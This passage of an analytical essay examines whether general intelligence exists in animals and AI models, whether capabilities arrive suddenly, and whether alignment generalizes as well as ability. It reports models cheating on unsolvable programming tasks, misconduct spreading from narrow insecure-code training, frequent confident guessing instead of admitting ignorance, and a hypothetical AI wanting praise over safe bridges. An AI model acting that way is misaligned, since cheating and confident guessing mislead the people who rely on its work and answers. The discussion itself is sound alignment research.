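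The journal published the review with 28 commentaries. *Coexistence of general intelligence and specialized modules* (2017) supports the view that general intelligence and specialized modules coexist, and describes the distinction between primary and secondary modules as essential. Arden and Zietsch (2017) state their main objection in their title, *An all-positive correlation matrix is not evidence of domain-general intelligence*, and also question ranking species by cognitive ability.

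Shuker, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *General intelligence does not help us understand cognitive evolution*, argue that the review confuses how specialized a mental process is with how scores vary between individuals. Two imaginary groups of mice illustrate the difference. In the first, every mouse has exactly the same all-purpose learning mechanism, which produces no general factor because the mice don't differ in it. In the second, the mice have only specialized mechanisms, but some had worms when they were young and do a little worse at everything, so there is a general factor even though none of the mice has general intelligence.

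Another commentary, *"Birdbrains" should not be ignored in studying the evolution of g* (2017), criticizes the review for relying heavily on mammals despite substantial evidence from birds. The ancestors of birds and mammals separated more than 300 million years ago. If both groups have a general factor, general intelligence may have evolved twice, which would fit the view that the world favors one way of solving problems. Alternatively, health and stress may produce a general factor in almost any animal.

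### One factor in AI benchmarks

Researchers have repeated Spearman's analysis with language models in place of people and benchmarks in place of mental tests. Ilić and Gignac took 591 models, excluding near-duplicates, from a public leaderboard in March 2024 and compared their scores on 12 tests of reasoning, reading, mathematics and general knowledge. Scores on every pair of tests were positively correlated, with an average correlation of 0.73.

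*Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) analyzed models from 21 families, each a series of models of different sizes from the same developer. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) found a general factor in the scores of 156 models on 10 benchmarks. The table gives the share of variance that the main factor explained in the studies by Ilić and Gignac, Ruan and colleagues, and Krakauer, who used a small set of models with complete scores.

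| Study | Models | Benchmarks | Variance explained by the main factor |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | 66% |
| Ruan and colleagues | 77 | 8 | nearly 80% |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | 90% |

All of these figures are higher than the usual 40% to 50% for humans, partly because of the tests. Benchmarks often have hundreds of questions, and models don't get tired, so random error lowers the correlations less. When Ilić and Gignac kept only the six shortest tests, the average correlation fell from 0.73 to 0.63. Their tests were also fairly similar, and none measured spatial ability.

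The factor is useful for prediction. Ruan and colleagues predicted GPT-4's performance as an agent from the benchmark scores of weaker models. But this kind of forecast works equally well whether one ability drives all the scores or many abilities happen to rise together.

### Size, training and the common cause

In the study by Ilić and Gignac, a model's number of weights correlated with the general factor at 0.54, so size accounts for about 29% of the variation in that factor in a straight-line fit. Scores rose sharply up to about 10 billion weights and more slowly after that.

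The amount of training matters as well. Ruan and colleagues estimated the computation used in training as

C ≈ 6ND,

where N is the number of weights and D is the number of tokens of training text. By this measure, a model with 7 billion weights and 2 trillion tokens took as much computation as one with 70 billion weights and 200 billion tokens. Within a family of models, the main component rose in a straight line with the logarithm of C, and the line accounted for more than 90% of the variation. Families differed in how much ability they got from the same computation, presumably because of their data and methods.

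This gives AI models a common cause that Thomson's imaginary people lack. Suppose a model is a pure bundle of heuristics, and no skill helps with any other. More computation still gives it more and better heuristics for every subject. If the score on each test correlates with computation at 0.85 and is otherwise independent of the other scores, any two tests will correlate at 0.85 × 0.85 = 0.72, almost exactly what Ilić and Gignac observed. So positive correlations, which were evidence against a bundle in Thomson's model, are not evidence against one here.

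Across a primary school, shoe size correlates with vocabulary because older children have bigger feet and larger vocabularies, but among children of the same age the two are only weakly related. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, acknowledges a similar effect in its own data. It found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between benchmarks, but some benchmarks include models from GPT-2 in 2019 to Claude Opus 4.5 in 2025, and models that far apart will rank in the same order on almost any test.

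Epoch AI's figures contain a small hint of something shared across subjects. The median correlation was 0.79 between benchmarks in the same category, such as two mathematics tests, and 0.68 between benchmarks in different categories. That gap is smaller than we might expect if each subject required separate skills, but overall progress could be large enough to hide differences between subjects.

Krakauer tried to reduce the effect of time by analyzing each period separately. In four benchmarks, the first component explained 92% of the variance among models from March 2023 to March 2024, and 64% among models from September 2024 onward, when developers had begun to train models specially for reasoning. This drop is weak evidence that a general ability is splitting into specialties, because the last group had only four models. The scores of four models can vary in no more than three independent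 directions, so the first component has to explain at least a third of the variance, and with random scores it would often explain more than half.

### Deep or contingent?

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* analyzed a wider range of tests than the studies in the table, including computer games and video. The first component explained about half the variance, and the second was barely distinguishable from noise. Models that scored high on the second component were good at acting as agents but weaker at vision and advanced mathematics. The top five were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, which is why the component is called "Claudiness".

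The analysis describes two worlds that would produce a dominant first component. In the "deep" world, a single ability underlies performance on tasks that look unrelated, so improving it improves everything. In the "contingent" world, each ability takes separate work, but developers fund all of them because customers want them all. Benchmark scores would look about the same in both worlds. Epoch AI treats the Claude component as slight evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic had concentrated on agentic coding and its models didn't become exceptional at advanced mathematics as a by-product. These models date from 2024 and 2025.

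Krakauer adds that developers know the benchmarks and work to raise their models' scores on them, which is a reason to expect the contingent pattern. People, by contrast, have not been bred to do well on vocabulary tests. Ilić and Gignac leave open whether their factor measures intelligence or achievement. A student who crammed every subject may get the same marks as one who learns quickly.

Epoch AI says one way to find out would be to test models on something unusual that they haven't trained on, and check whether the scores follow the general factor. But outsiders don't know what the models have trained on. Controlled transfer experiments avoid this problem by changing the training of one model at a time. In those experiments, practice in a domain helped most in that same domain.

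Even the number of factors depends on the analysis. The *ADELE technical blog* contrasts the single factor in Ilić's work with the three found in an earlier study. *From Benchmarks to Skills* (2025) extracted eight, including truthfulness and social judgment, and reported that adding parameters improved most of them only a little. That study used varimax rotation, which looks for factors that each load heavily on a few tests. This method tends to break up a general factor even when that factor would describe the data well.

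### What a similar overall score leaves open

Two test-takers can get the same score for different reasons. Haznitrama and colleagues gave humans and language models a memory game in which players open boxes to find hidden tokens. People made some mistakes when they had to remember their own moves, but scored almost perfectly with a written history. The models always had the full history, yet several scored near zero when the boxes appeared in a large picture. GPT-5's score rose from 0.631 to 0.989 when a text description accompanied the pictures. So people struggled to remember their moves, while the models struggled to use information they had been given. Stronger models have since replaced the ones tested.

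Current models differ greatly in how often they guess. Artificial Analysis, an independent testing company, asks models factual questions and calculates a guessing rate, which is the number of wrong answers divided by the total number of wrong answers, partial answers and admissions of not knowing. *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) reports that in November 2026 GPT-6.2 Astra ranked second both overall and in factual accuracy, but its guessing rate was 59%. The lowest rate in *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) was 4%, for Google's Gemini 4 Argon. If each model failed to answer 40 of 100 questions correctly, Astra would give about 24 wrong answers and Argon one or two.

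Overall ability doesn't explain this gap. *Gemini 4 Argon* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) reports that Argon and the earlier GPT-6 Astra both scored 53 on Artificial Analysis' general index in September. On an earlier edition of the factual test, that version of Astra guessed at a rate of 51%. Its predecessor had guessed at a rate of 92%, and Artificial Analysis (2026) found only a modest rise in accuracy between the two. OpenAI evidently changed how often its model guesses much more than it changed the model's factual knowledge.

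These figures aren't strong evidence against a single general ability, because how often a model guesses is partly a matter of policy. A student who loses no marks for wrong answers should guess on every question, regardless of ability. But anyone who relies on a model's answers about drug doses or case law needs to know whether it guesses when unsure, and they can't tell that from its rank on a general index.

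## Would general problem-solving appear suddenly?

None of the first four premises concerns timing. A general procedure could form over many generations of models, each a little better than the last at problems outside its training, and the core of the argument would still be right. Premise 5 is the claim that the procedure arrives suddenly. Ruthenis, who thinks general intelligence is all-or-nothing, is committed to something like this premise, but Yudkowsky and Soares are not.

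In 2022 Victoria Krakovna and colleagues at DeepMind separated three claims that people often conflate when discussing the sharp left turn. The basic claim is that abilities generalize far, so that a system does well in new domains without being tuned for them. The other two, which they treated as optional, are that abilities in different domains generalize at the same time and that this happens in a jump.

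Generalization can be far from the training data, simultaneous across fields, or sudden, and each can happen without the others. A model might become good at chemistry this year and at law three years later, without training on either. That would be far generalization, but neither simultaneous nor sudden. A network that groks modular addition suddenly goes from failing to nearly perfect in a short stretch of training, but it still can't do anything else. The distinction matters for safety because gradual progress lets developers study weaker versions of an ability first.

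### Many skills waiting for one

Krakovna and colleagues also described how a jump could happen when only one part of the system improves abruptly. Suppose a student can follow the ideas in physics, economics and statistics courses but never learned algebra. The student's understanding of each subject improves every month, but the exam results stay poor until the student learns algebra, and then they rise in all three. Krakovna and colleagues suggested that an AI's missing piece might be an understanding of its own situation, or a better way of learning from low-quality data.

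The mathematician Daniel Litt named another candidate in an interview with Epoch AI, before the mathematical results of late 2026. He thought models' inability to carry out very long tasks was the biggest obstacle to AI doing good research in mathematics, as it was to automating anything. If so, a model might already have had most of the mathematics it needed.

Success on long tasks can also appear to jump when no part of the system improves abruptly. Suppose a task takes ten steps and one mistake ruins the result. A model that gets each step right 80% of the time finishes 0.8¹⁰, or 11%, of such tasks. At 95% per step, it finishes 60%. The table adds two longer tasks.

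| Reliability per step | 10 steps | 50 steps | 200 steps |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 80% | 11% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| 90% | 35% | 0.5% | under 0.1% |
| 95% | 60% | 8% | under 0.1% |
| 99% | 90% | 61% | 13% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 95% | 82% |

Someone who tested only the 50-step task would see almost no improvement as per-step reliability rose from 80% to 90%, then a large jump between 95% and 99%. Real models can catch some of their own mistakes, which changes the numbers but not the overall pattern. In 2023 Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues argued that many reported jumps in language models were of this kind. On BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, more than 92% of the apparent jumps showed up under just two measures, both of which give no credit for nearly correct answers. When the researchers gave partial credit for arithmetic, the sudden improvement became gradual.

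The jump is still real for anyone who needs the whole task done, since a single fatal error can make a bridge design unusable. But the columns of the table also rise at different points. A model reaches a 50% chance of completing the 10-step task at about 93% reliability per step, the 50-step task at 98.6%, and the 200-step task at 99.7%. A steady gain in one shared ability would therefore unlock tasks one after another, with the longest last. It would look like a single jump only if many important tasks happened to be about equally long.

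### Many small jumps, one smooth curve

The usual argument for gradual improvement assumes the opposite, that a network learns many separate skills. As developers add data, weights and computing power, the average error of language models falls along a very regular curve. In 2023 Eric Michaud and colleagues at MIT showed how such a curve could result entirely from sudden gains in individual skills.

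In their model, a network either has a skill or lacks it, and it learns the most frequently needed skills first. The k-th most common skill comes up with a frequency proportional to k^(−(α+1)), where α is a positive constant. If the network has learned the first n skills, the error that remains comes from all the others, and adding up their frequencies gives

remaining error ∝ n^(−α).

If α = 1 and the network always fails when it needs a skill it lacks, it fails on about 5.8% of cases with 10 skills and about 0.6% with 100. Learning the 101st skill lowers the failure rate by only 0.006 percentage points. The network goes from always failing to always succeeding on the few cases that need this skill, but the change is too small to see in the average.

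Michaud and colleagues tested this on an artificial dataset with hundreds of parity tasks, some much more common than others. The network learned each task abruptly, while its overall error fell smoothly. They then compared how well language models of different sizes predicted individual words in ordinary text. For some words, predictions improved abruptly with model size. For others they improved gradually, perhaps because predicting those words takes several skills. A year later Yoonsoo Nam and colleagues solved a simplified version of the model exactly. With one fitted constant, their equations matched the points at which a real network learned each parity task as they varied its training time, data or size. However, they used the same artificial dataset, in which the tasks are separate by design.

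The same averaging explains why a sharp threshold in an experiment on one family of tasks need not appear in ordinary training. Suppose a network trains on 1,000 families and switches abruptly from memorizing to a general solution in each. The measured thresholds varied widely with the task and the network, so the families will not all switch together. If their thresholds are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale between a thousand and a million tasks, each doubling of the number of tasks causes about 100 more families to switch, a steady rise of about ten percentage points in the share with a general solution.

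This holds only if the families are independent. If 600 of them need the same missing component, they switch together and the average jumps by 60 points. Using the skills model to refute premise 5 would therefore be circular, because the model assumes that the families are independent, and the argument from shared structure is that they are not.

Language models contain at least one shared component that forms suddenly. In 2022 Catherine Olsson and colleagues at Anthropic found that induction heads, which continue a pattern from earlier in the text, form within a narrow window early in training. In the same window, the models became much better at using earlier text to predict later text, and the curve of their total error had a visible bump. The training data were ordinary mixed text, so mixing data does not always prevent sudden changes. Still, the bump was small relative to the whole curve,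 and induction heads do something fairly simple. The arithmetic heuristics that Nikankin and colleagues traced through the training of one model developed gradually.

### Thirty-two famous problems

Progress in mathematics seems to have jumped in 2026. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, djbinder (2026) ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and counted 32 of the top 100 as resolved in the previous six months, most of them during a wave of AI results. The previous record was four in a year, so the annual rate was 16 times as high.

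An open problem, though, is by definition one that human mathematicians have tried and failed to solve. AI could therefore get steadily better at mathematics for years without adding to the count of open problems solved, and then add a great deal soon after passing the level of the people who had tried. djbinder recalls that people were mocking models a few years ago because they couldn't multiply reliably. In the middle of 2025 models won gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for high-school students, and on November 20, 2026 Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis using internal Claude models. Progress was extremely fast, but it went through intermediate stages, and the count of open problems includes only the last of them.

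OpenAI's release of October 2026 is unusual in showing how often a model failed. According to *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026), OpenAI published 722 papers on 372 open problems, with full solutions for 63% of the problems and special cases for another 27%. The problems came from most of the broad areas of mathematics, and a typical one took about three hours of ordinary ChatGPT Pro computing. OpenAI had given its model about 4,000 problems, so the model made progress on roughly one in eleven, compared with 45% in an earlier announcement. If the lack of a single skill had been holding back progress on these problems, I would expect a model that gained that skill to make progress on more than a tenth of them.

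 That is only weak evidence, since the problems also differ enormously in difficulty.

Only 21% of the results were counterexamples, which a program can sometimes find by trying a huge number of cases. The rest were general proofs, so the model was doing more than searching quickly. A reaction by the mathematician Roman Sauer in Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026) suggests that it may have been applying the same tricks to different problems. Sauer recalls the common wisdom that mathematicians have only a few tricks, which they reuse. One of Sauer's own is to replace a geometric space with an object from ergodic theory, the study of how systems behave on average over time. Sauer found this trick in the solutions to two problems that "could not be farther apart".

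Both a library of shared parts and a general procedure with a good store of tricks would look like this from outside, so the anecdote is mainly evidence against an isolated bundle of skills. Since all the problems belong to mathematics, the wave of results shows that ability rose quickly across one very broad domain, but not that anything carried over to medicine or diplomacy.

### A faster pace

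Progress in AI has also sped up. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports an 11-week investigation by METR, an organization that evaluates AI models. METR reviewed internal performance data, computing budgets and employee surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current speed-up to AI assistance.

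Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, depending on how the benchmarks are analyzed, and falls to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the reasoning.

Cotra (2026) argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that if the estimate is right, AI must be speeding up the researchers by much more than a factor of two. Progress also comes from using more computing power for training, so doubling the overall rate of progress requires finding better algorithms two to three times as fast. Finding them takes both labor and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally and only labor grows, labor has to grow by the square of that speedup, or four to nine times. Cotra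 raises this to perhaps ten times, because the easy ideas run out sooner when research goes faster.

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, objects that a company with faster researchers would also buy more computing power for their experiments. Tadepalli uses a model in which

software progress ∝ labor^0.55 × research computing^0.45.

If only labor increased, it would have to grow 5.3-fold to make progress 2.5 times as fast. If research computing grows too, 2.5 times as much of each is enough. Allowing for the growth in computing, Tadepalli puts AI's share of the acceleration below half.

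Either way, a doubled pace means that a company is progressing faster, not that a network has suddenly changed. Models with a large library of programming skills could speed up research this much without any master process. The finding still matters for premise 5 because it offers a route to sudden change that doesn't depend on premise 3. Suppose the next gain in ability takes a year, and every equal gain after it takes half as long as the one before. All the later gains together would take one more year. Cotra calls such extrapolation naive, but notes that it would lead to superintelligence within a year. Whether the pace can keep compounding depends on how quickly ideas get harder to find and how fast computing power grows, neither of which depends on what is inside the models.

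Both sets of 2026 evidence come mostly from tasks whose answers can be checked. This might matter because, as the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes argued in early 2025, scientific progress requires people to generate ideas, select the good ones, and build on them. Mathematicians locked in a building for a month with pens and paper will come out knowing more mathematics, even without a computer to check their proofs, because they can tell which ideas make sense. In mathematics, proof-checking software can help AI systems pick out the good ideas, but no such software exists for military strategy or running a business.

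Byrnes thinks the sharp left turn will come when AI can do all of this by itself in any field. This is also his answer to Pope, whose account of human culture, he says, covers how ideas are passed on but leaves out how they are sorted. Byrnes did not expect the change overnight, and guessed that it would take longer than a single training run.

### Do goals have anything to pull them into place?

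Soares expects an AI's abilities to spread to new domains but not its alignment, because false beliefs lead to mistakes it can learn from in any domain, while wanting the wrong thing doesn't cause mistakes of this kind. For example, an AI that believes steel beams can carry twice their real load will design bridges that fall down, and it can correct its belief by studying the wreckage. An AI that wants praise instead of safe bridges may understand steel perfectly, and learning more about steel won't change what it wants.

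Beren Millidge argued the reverse in 2024, that alignment probably generalizes *further* than abilities. Knowing what one wants is usually easier than achieving it. For example, nearly everyone has a firm opinion about whether someone should create a deadly new virus, though hardly anyone could create one. An AI that has learned human preferences from text and feedback could likewise apply them to plans far beyond its current abilities. Preferences also share some structure across situations, since honesty toward a patient has a lot in common with honesty toward a client.

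Byrnes sees some merit in both positions. He accepts that Millidge's point fits AI as people used it at the time, with humans sorting the ideas. But he worries about a system that keeps learning by itself and so creates options that its training never covered. He imagines a designer who gave early humans a taste for sugar so that they would eat fruit, and who returns 100,000 years later to find ice cream. People still have the same taste for sugar, but they have found new ways to satisfy it. Knowing what the designer had intended would not make anyone give up ice cream, and an AI may likewise understand human wishes very well without being motivated by them.

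Experiments can at least test whether good behavior spreads between domains. *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues, June 2026) describes a controlled study of this at OpenAI. The researchers wrote criteria for 15 traits, such as truthfulness and openness to correction, and generated realistic conversations that tested those traits in 12 domains. They trained one copy of a model with ordinary RL. For another copy, they replaced 5% of the training data with these conversations and rewarded the traits. With the same amount of computation, the second copy did better on 44 of 53 separate tests of alignment and related behavior, and its scores across all 53 were 9.1 percentage points higher on average.

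In a narrower version of the experiment, the researchers took the 5% only from conversations about health, such as medication and symptoms, and tested the model on other subjects. It beat the ordinary copy on 17 of 19 tests. On programming tasks that cannot be solved honestly, its score for not cheating rose from 0.136 to 0.400. The choice of conversations alone did not explain the broader gains. When the researchers used the multi-domain conversations but rewarded general helpfulness instead of the traits, they found no significant improvement on any of ten representative tests.

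So goals, or at least habits of conduct, do share structure that training can use, but bad conduct can spread as well as good. Earlier studies found that models trained on a narrow kind of misconduct, such as writing insecure code, began to behave badly in unrelated situations. A false belief about steel causes errors wherever steel is involved, whatever the training favored. But here the reward determined which kind of conduct spread, and the people who wrote the reward had to get it right.

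A comparison in the same study favors Soares. Scores on different alignment tests had an average rank correlation of only 0.107 across a range of OpenAI's models, while Ilić and Gignac found an average correlation of 0.73 between ability tests. Part of the gap may have nothing to do with goals, because the two figures come from different sets of models and increasing a model's size raises most ability scores together. Jagadeesh and colleagues still found more common structure among the alignment tests than chance would produce.

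Other training methods have spread good behavior less successfully. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* studies models given documents about aligned or misaligned AI partway through training. The documents affected behavior on tests that resembled them, but the effect shrank as the tests became less similar. In realistic conversations and agent tasks, a model trained on documents about aligned AI scored about the same as one trained on documents about misaligned AI.
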